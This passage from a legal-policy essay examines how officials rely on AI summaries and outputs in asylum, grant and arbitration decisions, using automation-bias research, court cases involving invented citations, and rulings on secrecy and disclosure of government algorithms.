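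The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gave a similar warning in *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1984), a case about new rules on what lorry firms could charge for small loads. It said that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach their duty to consider the public's comments. Ascher and Lewis think an agency could breach that duty by letting a language model analyse the comments and approving its work without real review, though they admit that the limits of the rule are unclear.

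These cases all concern ministers or heads of agencies, who make too many decisions to read every file. A Home Office caseworker is much closer to the evidence, and the department instructs caseworkers to read all of it. An English court would therefore probably be less willing to let a caseworker rely on a summary alone. It is harder to say how a court would treat an official who has read both the summary and the evidence.

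### What people do with software's advice

*Automation bias*, first studied among pilots and doctors, is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it independently. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies and pooled the few that were similar enough to combine. In those studies, when the software was wrong, people who had its advice were about 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without it.

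Experiments on government decisions have produced weaker results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make a decision about teachers, based on a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspected had made officials more alert to discrimination.

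This is fairly good evidence that officials do not simply obey computers. It is less reassuring about summaries, because participants had the contradictory evidence in front of them in a few lines, while an asylum official has to find it in a long transcript. Readers can also recognize a prediction as a prediction and disagree with it, whereas a summary line such as "Claimant walks to local shops" looks like a fact. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models write fluent explanations, which make their output seem more credible than older kinds of automated advice.

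The order in which officials see the summary and the evidence also matters. In Agudo and colleagues (2024), volunteers played judges and received advice from an algorithm that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before reaching their own view. The Home Office's marking form calls an ACS summary a "case-orientation aid", and people normally use such an aid before reading the transcript. An official who has just read that an applicant spent a day in custody may take a later passage about three weeks as confusion on the applicant's part.

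Instructions to be careful do not necessarily help. In an experiment with a dashboard for choosing job applicants, people who learned that the system made errors checked its output more thoroughly, but people who were reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. British departments mostly remind officials that they remain accountable for their decisions. The experiment suggests it would be better to tell caseworkers that 45 of 203 ACS summaries failed a check, and to show them some of the failures.

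In at least one clear case, officials adopted a model's output wholesale. In 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of arts and humanities grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that the department used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants, including one for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in 1873. The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. In May 2026 a federal court rejected this argument and treated the model's classifications as the government's own. These officials wanted to cancel grants, so the case is poor evidence of how a conscientious caseworker behaves, but it shows that having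 a person in the process does little to guarantee an independent reading of the evidence.

### Faults that a careful reader can miss

An official who compares a summary with the transcript should notice an invented event, but smaller distortions are harder to spot. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by language models with the original scientific texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to do so. GPT-4o, the model behind ACS, was among the worst. Prompts that told the models to avoid inaccuracy made them overgeneralize more.

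Although interviews differ from scientific papers, Ruth Calder's case contains the same kind of mistake. She said she could reach the corner shop "on a good day", which became "Claimant walks to local shops" in the summary. An official who reads the summary and then finds the shop in the transcript may well conclude that the summary is right.

Other faults can't be seen in any single case. Rickman (2025) had language models summarise the social-care notes of 617 older people from a London council, along with copies in which the person's gender was changed, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's and used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences. Councils allocate care by need, so a woman whose summary plays down her needs might receive less care.

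A social worker reading one of Gemma's summaries would probably find nothing wrong with it, because every statement might be true and the bias would appear only in a comparison with the summary of an otherwise identical man. Reading the original notes would reduce the harm, since they describe the needs in full, but it would not alert anyone to the bias. Because Gemma and Llama 3 produced different results, finding no bias in one model is weak evidence about another. Both models are now old, and the study did not cover GPT-4o.

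Social workers in Britain already use AI to transcribe and write up their meetings. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 of them from 17 local authorities. Many liked the tools, which saved them time and let them pay attention to the person instead of their notebook. But they also described serious errors, including a tool that recorded a client as having suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned suicide. Social workers spent anywhere from a few minutes to about an hour checking the notes. The interviews cannot establish how common such errors are, but they do show that some professionals spend much longer checking than others.

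*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child-welfare work, found that language models could not by themselves reproduce how caseworkers reach a decision. Caseworkers go back over a case and talk it through, and they often still have doubts after it closes. A summary can easily leave out those doubts.

Reading the evidence may also fail to cure a faulty summary when the evidence is a transcript written by software, because the transcript may itself be wrong. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran about 13,000 recordings through a 2023 version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found that roughly 1% of the transcripts contained phrases nobody had said. Almost two-fifths of those invented phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence. Newer models may do better. But if a summary repeats an error in the transcript,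 an official who compares the two will find that they agree, and will need the recording to find the mistake.

### What the 23 minutes can mean

In the ACS pilot, officials spent about 49 minutes on each transcript instead of 72. Illingworth argues that they saved those 23 minutes only to the extent that they used the summary in place of the record. If so, ministers cannot claim both that the tool saves this time and that officials read every document as carefully as before.

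The figures alone do not prove that. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. The table shows how fast an official would have had to read transcripts of three possible lengths if they had spent the whole time reading.

| Length of transcript | Speed over 72 minutes | Speed over 49 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 words | 111 words a minute | 163 words a minute |
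| 12,000 words | 167 words a minute | 245 words a minute |
| 16,000 words | 222 words a minute | 327 words a minute |

If the average transcript had 8,000 words, officials with a summary still had time to read all of it and make notes. If it had 16,000, most of them must have skimmed it. The Home Office could show which figure is closer by publishing the transcripts' word counts alongside the times.

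The average may also combine two different groups. If careful officials still took 72 minutes, and 37% of reviews were ten-minute glances at the transcript by officials who trusted the summary, the average would be 49 minutes. That would be alarming, but the average would be the same if everyone read the whole transcript somewhat faster, which would be harmless.

Supporters of the tool can reasonably say that a summary speeds up reading without replacing it. Interviews jump back and forth in time, and an official who already knows the names, dates and places need not keep turning back or write out a chronology. A summary may even improve the reading. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), both human reviewers choosing papers for a review of time pressure in software teams missed one that was mainly about time pressure, and both language models picked it out. People reading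 unaided overlook things too, so it would be unfair to compare officials who use ACS with an imaginary official who misses nothing.

But in that study the reviewers made their own choices before looking at the model's reasons, whereas ACS gives officials the summary at the start. The Home Office could get much of the same benefit by having officials read the transcript, note the main facts, and only then open the summary to check for anything they missed. That would save less time, possibly none, and saving time is the tool's main purpose.

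The pilot may also have saved more time than careful officials can save now, because specialists had screened its summaries first. Shorey (2025) warns in *AI and Government Workers*, a report for the American think tank the Roosevelt Institute, that transcription and summarising tools can add to public employees' workload. An official could easily lose the 23 minutes saved by having to check each sentence of a summary against a long transcript without source links. If large time savings persist in live use, that would therefore be some evidence, though not proof, that officials are not checking the summaries.

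### Data that would settle the matter

The Home Office could find out most of this at modest cost. Its casework software could record when an official opened the transcript and the summary, and how long each stayed open. If many officials had a 50-page transcript open for only five minutes, nobody could claim that they had read it. These *reading logs* would be weaker evidence that an official did read a transcript, because a document can be open without being read. Staff might object to the surveillance, so the department could log a sample of cases and remove the officials' names.

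The department could test more directly whether reading the evidence makes up for a faulty summary. It could give caseworkers mock claims, each with the full transcript and a summary that contains known mistakes, such as a missing detention or a wrong date. It could then count how many mistakes each caseworker caught, and check whether those who missed them were more likely to refuse the claim. Some caseworkers should get only the transcript, to show how many of the same facts people overlook without a summary.

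Only a randomised trial on real claims would show whether ACS changes outcomes. Officials would decide randomly chosen claims with a summary and the rest without one. The pilot would have been too small even if the department had assigned its cases at random. If about half of claims succeed, comparing 334 cases with 95 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference in success rates only when that difference is at least about 16 percentage points. To detect a five-point difference, the department would need about 1,560 claims in each group, which is feasible for a tool that every caseworker has.

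American researchers have run a trial like this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score for some newly arrested people, chosen at random, and not for others. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. People's habits can also change as they get used to a tool, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways of designing experiments to allow for that. An official might check every line of a summary in the first week and very little by the sixth month, so the trial should last long enough to detect such a change.

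Appeals would give a partly independent measure of quality, because a tribunal judge looks at the evidence afresh. If refusals made with a summary were overturned on appeal more often than refusals made without one, that would be strong evidence of harm. But the results would take many months to arrive, and they would miss people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal, as well as people who were wrongly granted asylum and had no reason to appeal. Reviewers would therefore need to check a sample of both refusals and grants, without knowing which claims had involved a summary.

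The Home Office could start a smaller inquiry at once with the 45 live summaries that failed its specialists' check. For each claim, it could compare the summary with the transcript and the decision to see whether the mistake affected the official's reasons. Where it did, the official's reading had not cured the fault, and the applicant would have a good case for a fresh decision.

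## How hidden AI use has come to light in court

If an official relied on a faulty summary, the applicant may win a fresh decision, but only if somebody discovers the fault. In 2026, four courts dealt with decisions that showed signs of AI use or turned out to involve it, although nobody had told the people affected. In New York, documents prove that officials used ChatGPT. A Quebec judge inferred the use of AI from the text of a decision, and a British judge suspected it. In a refugee case before Canada's Federal Court, nobody raised the question of AI use.

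### A country note that nobody could find

A Moroccan woman sought asylum in Britain with her child. She described a forced marriage in childhood, rape and years of violence, and feared that her husband, a convicted criminal, would kill her. The Home Office refused the claim, citing a July 2021 country policy note as evidence that Morocco adequately protected women in her position.

The Law Platform, relaying the Guardian in July 2026, reports that the Upper Tribunal could not find the note and that the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm it existed. The department first pointed to an archive that did not contain it, then produced an unpublished internal note that it had not disclosed during the case. That note recorded widespread child marriage and the lack of an explicit law against marital rape, and it did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for such women.

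The judge concluded that the cited note had apparently never existed, and thought the references to it "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence". If AI had invented it, he considered that "an extremely serious failing". He compared the missing note to "bogus evidence" and treated the department's reliance on it as a serious procedural irregularity, which it would be whether a person or a program had made it up. The woman's appeal was still open when The Law Platform reported the ruling, and the Home Office's response did not address AI.

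AI use in this case therefore remains a suspicion. An official could have confused the internal note with a published one, although that would not explain why the refusal relied on a conclusion that was not in the internal note. If software was responsible, it might not have been the department's own policy search tool, since inspectors had also found staff using Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters. The tribunal could ask the Home Office whether the official used AI, which tool they used, and whether the text it produced survives.

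The Upper Tribunal mainly hears appeals from a lower tribunal, so another judge had probably already considered the refusal without noticing the problem. Anyone could have noticed it by searching the published notes. If the official had instead attributed the same false conclusion to the real internal note, the woman's lawyer could not have looked it up, and the mistake might have survived the appeal.

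### A quotation from no known judgment

*Horvath v Canada*, which the Federal Court decided on 3 November 2026, began with a similar discovery. Canada had given a Hungarian man refugee protection in 2016. The government later learned that Hungary had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said that he hadn't known about the conviction and that his former police force had invented the charges. In 2024 a member of the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, took away his status.

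The Refugee Convention excludes people who committed a serious non-political crime before they reached the country of refuge, so the case depended on whether harassment was serious enough. To show that it was, the member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" this, but did not name the ruling. Justice Grant found that the quotation did not appear in any Federal Court ruling. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real ruling, or an accurate paraphrase of the law, but he sent the case back because the member had used an invented quotation to answer the central question.

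It was "completely unclear" to him where the quotation came from. According to Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, nobody mentioned AI in the proceedings. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that the member used it and thinks the member misunderstood the large volume of case law that the government had filed. The board says that it directs members not to use AI tools to write decisions. That does not prove the member avoided AI, as the Home Office's experience with Copilot shows, but Ivanyi had good reason to blame AI if he thought it was responsible. *Horvath* is best treated as an unexplained error, and it shows that a claimant can win without explaining how the error arose.

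### The arbitrator's five sources

A Quebec judge set a decision aside because of the use of AI itself. Centre de santé Osman, a company that provides residential care, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period before its first resident arrived. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in late 2021, and Osman's trade association served notice in August 2024. A year later an arbitrator, whom the parties had chosen from an agreed list, dismissed the claim as too late.

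In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a company and its association asked the Quebec Superior Court to set aside an arbitrator's award, arguing that AI had written it. Quebec's courts cannot set aside an award just because it is wrong in law, but they can if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. Justice Sheehan examined the five sources that supported the arbitrator's own reasoning, which were an article, three court judgments and an arbitration ruling. None of them existed. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated cases. A real decision with a number resembling that of the arbitration ruling did concern a 30-day limit, but the limit came from the Labour Code and not, as the arbitrator had written, from a contract.

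The health authority objected that no expert had shown the arbitrator used AI. Justice Sheehan replied that a civil claimant only has to prove that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and that the evidence showed the sources did not exist. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. The court set the award aside and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

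This conclusion rests on two inferences. The first, that a language model wrote the passages with the false sources, is strong, because a person working from real books would be unlikely to invent every source. The second, that the arbitrator did not really decide the case, is easier to dispute. He had heard the parties for half a day and may have decided that the claim was late before asking a program to write the reasons. Justice Sheehan answered that writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. He also relied on the parties' choice of this particular arbitrator and on the arbitrator's duty to keep his deliberations confidential.

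The judge did not object to research assistants, clerks or help with translation, provided that the decision-maker remains responsible for the text. Not every false reference would invalidate an award, and he accepted that the result could be different if AI had played a minimal part or affected a less important issue. He also left open whether a court hearing an ordinary judicial review might uphold a reasonable decision despite such a breach.

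Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, explains that Canadian decision-makers were already not allowed to delegate the writing of reasons to a party, a lawyer or tribunal staff, and that the court has added AI to the list. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* cautions that the case concerned a private arbitration, not a decision under a statute. But the basic rule that someone given a power to decide must exercise it personally, unless the law allows otherwise, is common in public law.

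The health authority also relied on the Chinook visa cases, including *Haghshenas*. Justice Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence there showed that an officer had made the decision, and he quoted the immigration department's statement that Chinook contains no AI. His reasoning would help Ruth Calder if an official had let a language model write her refusal and signed it without checking. It would help her much less against the summariser, because an official who reads a summary and then decides is closer to a judge who uses a clerk, which the ruling permits.

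### From 27 documents to 3,700

The New York case is the clearest because the claimants obtained the prompts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT to help pick out grants for cancellation in April 2025. The grants came from a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, and were worth over $100 million. The judgment in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) quotes the form letter, which attributed the cancellations to the agency's changed priorities and did not mention AI. DOGE staff drafted and sent the letters and typed in the signature of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT either.

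Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE staff members involved, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the agency's own staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and limited each answer to fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how the model interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes and for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses.

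McDonald saw some of these explanations in a spreadsheet before the cancellations. He told Fox by email that the agency had no justification for cancelling a grant if the explanation showed no connection with DEI. He had noticed the bad reasoning without knowing that a machine wrote it, but the DOGE staff rejected his recommendation.

The grant recipients sued. American courts normally review an agency's decision on the record, meaning the documents the agency considered, which the agency itself files. The government filed 27 documents, none of which showed who had chosen the grants or how. In December 2025 Judge McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record, ordered the government to complete it and allowed *discovery*, in which each side can obtain the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including evidence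 of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The ACLS, one of the organisations that sued, filed discovery documents about the ChatGPT process in March 2026 (ACLS, 2026). The judge found that someone had wrongly told the court that the first record was complete.

Discovery also changed the legal result. In 2025, before the documents emerged, the judge froze the cancellations because they probably punished recipients for their viewpoints, but the recipients had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. They proved it with the emails and sworn testimony, and on 7 May 2026 the judge ruled that DOGE had no statutory power to make the cancellations, which also violated freedom of speech and equal protection. According to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an entry on a university website about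 the First Amendment, she permanently barred the government from giving the cancellations effect.

ChatGPT mattered mainly as evidence of motive. Ascher notes that the explanation for one cancelled grant was that it "explore[d] a Black-led project", and that such open evidence of discrimination is extremely rare. The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. The judge compared this argument to a comedian's old excuse, "The devil made me do it", according to *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense*, a note by the American law firm Sidley.

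Sidley also reports that the court noted there was no example of a person reading ChatGPT's explanation, disagreeing with it and acting differently. Looking for such examples would be a useful test elsewhere. If Home Office officials check ACS summaries against transcripts, the department should be able to produce cases in which they found a summary wrong and set it aside. Its feedback inbox has received very few reports so far.

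In Quebec, Justice Sheehan treated AI as an unauthorised substitute for the arbitrator. In the United States, Judge McMahon treated it as a tool and held that the DOGE staff who used it lacked authority. Her approach suits most government software better, because an authority can hardly deny responsibility for a tool it chose. It also spares courts from deciding how much of a decision a machine must write before the decision stops being a person's.

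### Why no court ruled on a right to notice

None of these four rulings established that people have a right to know that AI is involved in their case. The Quebec claimants first argued that the arbitrator violated their right to be heard, but they withdrew the argument at the hearing.

One practical reason is that a claimant who discovers an invented source already has a stronger argument than a complaint that nobody disclosed the AI use. The judge can see that the decision lacks a proper basis and order a new one without deciding whether a general duty of notice exists. Arguing lack of notice would also raise the harder question of what the person would have done if told. The Moroccan woman did not need to show that she would have answered the country note differently, because there was nothing to answer.

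Another reason is that earlier courts had made the use of software seem irrelevant. The judge in *Haghshenas* thought it did not matter because an officer had made the decision. An argument about delegation challenges the assumption that an officer decided, and an argument about a false source can succeed even if one did. But a court could accept an argument about notice, agreeing that the authority should have told the person about its software, and still conclude that the officer's decision was sound.

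Irrationality, the claim that no reasonable official would have reasoned this way, also has limits. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* points out that American courts must strike down decisions based on factors that Congress did not intend an agency to consider, but may be unable to tell which factors influenced a model's output. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. In New York this was hardly a problem, because Fox had written the unlawful criterion into the prompt. Someone who suspects that a summariser plays down women's illnesses would find no such instruction and would have to compare many summaries.

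These older grounds help people who have found an error, but they don't help the next applicant. The Home Office could replace the Moroccan woman's refusal with a properly sourced one and still not tell anyone about its tools.

### How a person can prove AI use without notice

The Quebec ruling makes proof easier in one respect. In *Pjetracaj*, the Federal Court wanted "clear evidence" that Chinook had done harm. In the Quebec case, Justice Sheehan accepted false citations as evidence and applied the ordinary balance of probabilities. But the two courts were answering different questions. False citations can show that a language model wrote a passage, but not how a spreadsheet or summary affected an officer's view of the evidence.

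Administrative Law Matters suggests that if a decision contains invented sources or other signs of generative AI, a court might be justified in lifting deliberative secrecy and requiring the decision-maker to explain how they used it, including the prompts. In the Moroccan case, this could settle whether AI was involved. It would also protect officials who made an honest mistake, since a false source can reach a decision without the official using AI. Administrative Law Matters notes that decision-makers may lawfully copy a party's submissions, which may contain material invented by AI.

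The proposal depends on the decision containing a suspicious sign, and not every sign is enough. The three entries with identical times in *Ilyas* did not persuade the Federal Court that a machine had decided the case, and they could equally have come from an officer saving three notes at once. In England the duty of candour may help, but only once a claim is under way. The New York claimants could point to near-identical letters that more than 1,400 people received within days, which suggested that nobody had considered the grants individually. A single asylum seeker has only one letter and cannot make that comparison.

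### Omissions and invented sources

Three of the four cases began with a source that did not exist, and the fourth depended on compelled disclosure. The sample is fairly small, and it is skewed because a decision reaches court only when someone has found something to complain about. The cases therefore show how people find AI errors, but almost nothing about how common the errors are.

British cases about material filed by the parties show the same bias on a larger scale. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) lists confirmed and suspected incidents, and warns that an entry does not prove AI use. By Lee's provisional count, 64 of the 100 entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, 18 involve lawyers or law firms, and 18 are mixed or unclear. Opponents and judges look up the cases that parties cite, so they tend to discover fake ones. Courts can also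 call lawyers to account, as the Upper Tribunal did in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* after the actual or suspected use of AI produced fake citations. That procedure does not cover officials who write refusal letters.

An error is easiest to prove when the correct information is recorded elsewhere. *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says* (McNicol, 2026) reports a case before New Zealand's Court of Appeal in which an automated Ministry of Justice system had produced inaccurate criminal history reports. People usually know what convictions they have, and court files can confirm it. A lawyer quoted in the article thinks the ruling suggests that people can challenge AI-driven government decisions. The case is only loosely comparable with the other four, since it concerns a faulty automated system more than the discovery of hidden AI.

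An omission gives the person nothing to look up. An applicant may still notice, as Fatemah Mehrara did, that the reasons ignore something important. But the letter will not show whether an official skimmed the transcript, disbelieved that part of it or trusted a bad summary, and nobody will check the other summaries for the same fault.

Better tools may make this imbalance worse. Lee expected the technology to have largely ended false citations by now, and was wrong. But software that links each statement to a real document should eventually reduce citations to country notes that do not exist, while leaving omissions as hard to see as before. Courts could then see fewer AI cases even if summaries kept omitting the same facts, so a fall in cases would be weak evidence that the summaries had improved.

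## When secrecy can justify withholding how a system works

The New York claimants saw the ChatGPT prompt only because a judge ordered the government to hand over its documents. Authorities that resist disclosure usually cite trade secrets, the risk that people will game the system, the need to protect investigations, or national security. They may want to withhold the code, the instructions, the criteria and their weights, or the output about one person, and a reason that justifies withholding the weights may not justify withholding the output.

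### Trade secrets

A company that has spent years on a scoring tool could lose its market if a rival obtained the code through a claimant's lawsuit, and fewer firms might then sell to governments. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that secrecy helps innovation only where a developer needs it to recover its costs. If officials write the software or pay a firm to design it, the public has already paid those costs. Disclosure is a more serious concern when a public body buys a product that the firm also sells to others.

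From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on a score that it paid SAS, a software company, to calculate. The score compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in tests with the state average. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its software even to the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district.

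In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss teachers' claim that secrecy about how their scores were calculated denied them due process. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. They had questioned the laboratory's director about its methods, but they won because the samples no longer existed and nobody could test them again. The teachers could not check their scores either. The school district admitted that any teacher who tried to reproduce a score would fail. It also would not promptly correct a single mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

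The district objected that the constitution does not let teachers put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Judge Smith agreed, but he did not think those secrets allowed the district to violate its employees' rights. The proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The consequences of choosing a tool it cannot explain therefore fall on the public body rather than the firm.

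Judge Smith only let the claim continue and did not make a final ruling on it. He rejected the argument that the scores were irrational, reasoning that governments may use "blunt tools". The district later settled, and the American Federation of Teachers announced that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

A court may allow a secret score if it has limited influence on the decision. In *State v Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Houston's school district similarly argued that its score was only one factor, but Judge Smith did not believe that a hearing officer would disregard the score the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

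### A program the state wrote itself

Spain's government owned BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, so it had no supplier to protect. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that they must follow. Rejected applicants get no reasons. In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public bodies, asked for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. According to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO had prevented eligible people from receiving the discount.

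The transparency regulator ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a description of what the program did and a list of test cases, and two courts thought this was enough. Before Spain's Supreme Court, the state argued that:

- it held the copyright in the code;
- hackers who read the code could find unknown flaws and reach connected tax and social-security records, including details of disability or domestic abuse;
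- a refused applicant needed to prove only that they met the published conditions, not that the program had gone wrong.

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo ordered the state to give Civio the code for BOSCO. The court accepted that copyright applied, but reasoned that the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. The state could also limit misuse by making Civio promise not to distribute the code or use it for any other purpose.

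The judges accepted that disclosure could make security flaws more serious. But that is true of any software, so if that risk alone justified secrecy, nobody could ever obtain public code. The judges pointed out that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, and that outside experts can find flaws officials have missed. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf gives a similar example in the comparative chapter by Zußner, Wang and other contributors, from Estonia, which puts its open-source government AI components online. The court also thought a functional description was not enough, because only the code would show whether BOSCO followed the law.

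The ruling would help less with a tool like ACS. The judges stressed that BOSCO made the decision itself and gave no reasons, and that no independent body supervised such programs. Despite winning, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, seven years after requesting it, and made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026.

### Cheating and complying

If a tax office announced that it checked only expense claims above £5,000, some people would claim £4,999. Governments have a real interest in preventing this. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour that wins people a favourable decision they do not deserve, and they argue that disclosure seriously increases the risk only if four conditions hold:

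- the tool measures something that only roughly stands for what the authority wants to know;
- the disclosure concerns facts that people can change;
- changing them is worth the cost;
- the change improves the result without making the person any more eligible.

Suppose a fraud model adds points to benefit claims that arrive after midnight. A cheat who learned this could easily wait until morning and would be no more entitled to the money, so all four conditions hold. If Ruth Calder learns instead that the agency gives more weight to medical letters from the past six months, she may ask her physiotherapist for a new one. The agency would then have better evidence, which it should want. Disclosure can also help people correct a tool's mistakes, for example by choosing a diagnosis that the matching software will not turn into "back pain".

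Disclosing some information carries almost no risk of gaming, because people cannot change their age or past convictions and have no control over a developer's training data. Cofone and Strandburg also consider error rates safe to publish. If a tool's mistakes fall mainly on one group or in one direction, they would presume that the authority must explain itself and disclose more. They distrust officials' own judgement because secrecy can hide bias and poor work as well as hinder cheating.

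This proposal is sensible but harder to apply to fraud than to most decisions. An agency usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates, so it knows much less about the fraud its model missed. The agency also compiles the figures itself, so someone outside it would need to check them.

### Secret investigative methods

Police and border agencies sometimes need to hide a technique so that it keeps working, or to avoid warning a suspect. In *Barre v Canada* (2022), the government's argument for secrecy failed because the technique had produced the evidence against the two women in the case. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh had obtained refugee status in Canada as Somalis. The government later tried to cancel it, alleging that they were Kenyans who had entered the country on study permits under other names. Its evidence included comparisons between photographs of the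 women and of the Kenyan students.

The women suspected that the border agency had found the matches with facial recognition software from Clearview AI, an American company. They argued that such software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The government would not disclose its method, claiming that Canada's Privacy Act protected the details of its investigation. The refugee tribunal accepted this argument and cancelled their status.

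Justice Go of the Federal Court set the decision aside. She held that the tribunal had acted unfairly by admitting the photo comparisons without requiring the government to disclose how it had obtained them. She did not find that the agency had used Clearview, and the women did not have to prove that it had. In *Haghshenas*, by contrast, the same court considered the Chinook software irrelevant because an officer had decided the application. Facial recognition, if the agency used it, would have produced the main allegation against the women.

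The agency could have protected its method by proving the women's identity another way, such as with fingerprints or school records. The Houston district had much the same choice, since an authority can't always keep its method secret and still rely on the result.

### National security and the minimum a person must know

Courts are most willing to accept secrecy when disclosure could expose an informant or an intelligence operation, but even then European judges have required that a minimum amount of information be shared.

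*Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned men the British government suspected of terrorism and had placed under control orders, which imposed restrictions such as long daily curfews. The judges who reviewed the orders had seen evidence the men had not. A *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, could see that evidence and challenge it for the men, but could not normally discuss it with them. Following a recent ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, the House of Lords held that each man must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government could withhold its sources and much of the detail, but it could not rely decisively on secret evidence while telling the man only general assertions. Lord Hoffmann agreed with regret, because he thought the European ruling was wrong.

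This minimum does not always apply. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination was not entitled to even a gist, as his liberty was not at stake. A benefit claimant might be refused a gist for the same reason.

EU law also requires secrecy to be necessary. Britain refused to readmit ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived there for about fifteen years. In *ZZ* (C-300/11, 2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state must prove to a court that disclosure would actually harm its security. Even then, the person must learn the essence of the grounds against them. The evidence itself can stay secret if revealing it would endanger people or expose investigative methods.

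*Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020) concerned two Pakistani students whom Romania expelled in 2012. The judges who ordered their removal had read classified documents, but the students learned little more than the numbers of the legal provisions involved. Soon after the first ruling, the intelligence service issued a press release that described the accusations in more detail. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated the 1984 protocol on expulsions. It reasoned that a state that tells a person less must do more to protect them in other ways.

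None of these cases concerned software. *AF (No 3)*, *ZZ* and *Muhammad* help a person learn the accusation, but not necessarily how the authority reached it. This works if the person can deny the accusation, such as having attended a meeting, but it works badly if the authority calls an applicant's account "vague" because it relied on a poor summary.

### Sharing part of a secret

Courts can choose between several compromises, which protect a secret to different degrees and suit different kinds of mistake.

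| Compromise | Who examines the secret material | Main weakness for software |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | Nobody on the person's side | The authority writes the gist and may repeat the tool's error in it |
| Disclosure to the judge alone | The judge | The judge hears one side and may not understand the system |
| Special advocate | A lawyer with security clearance | The lawyer may not be able to ask the person about an error, and may lack technical help |
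| Expert bound to confidence | A specialist who promises not to reveal it | The expert costs money and may get incomplete access |

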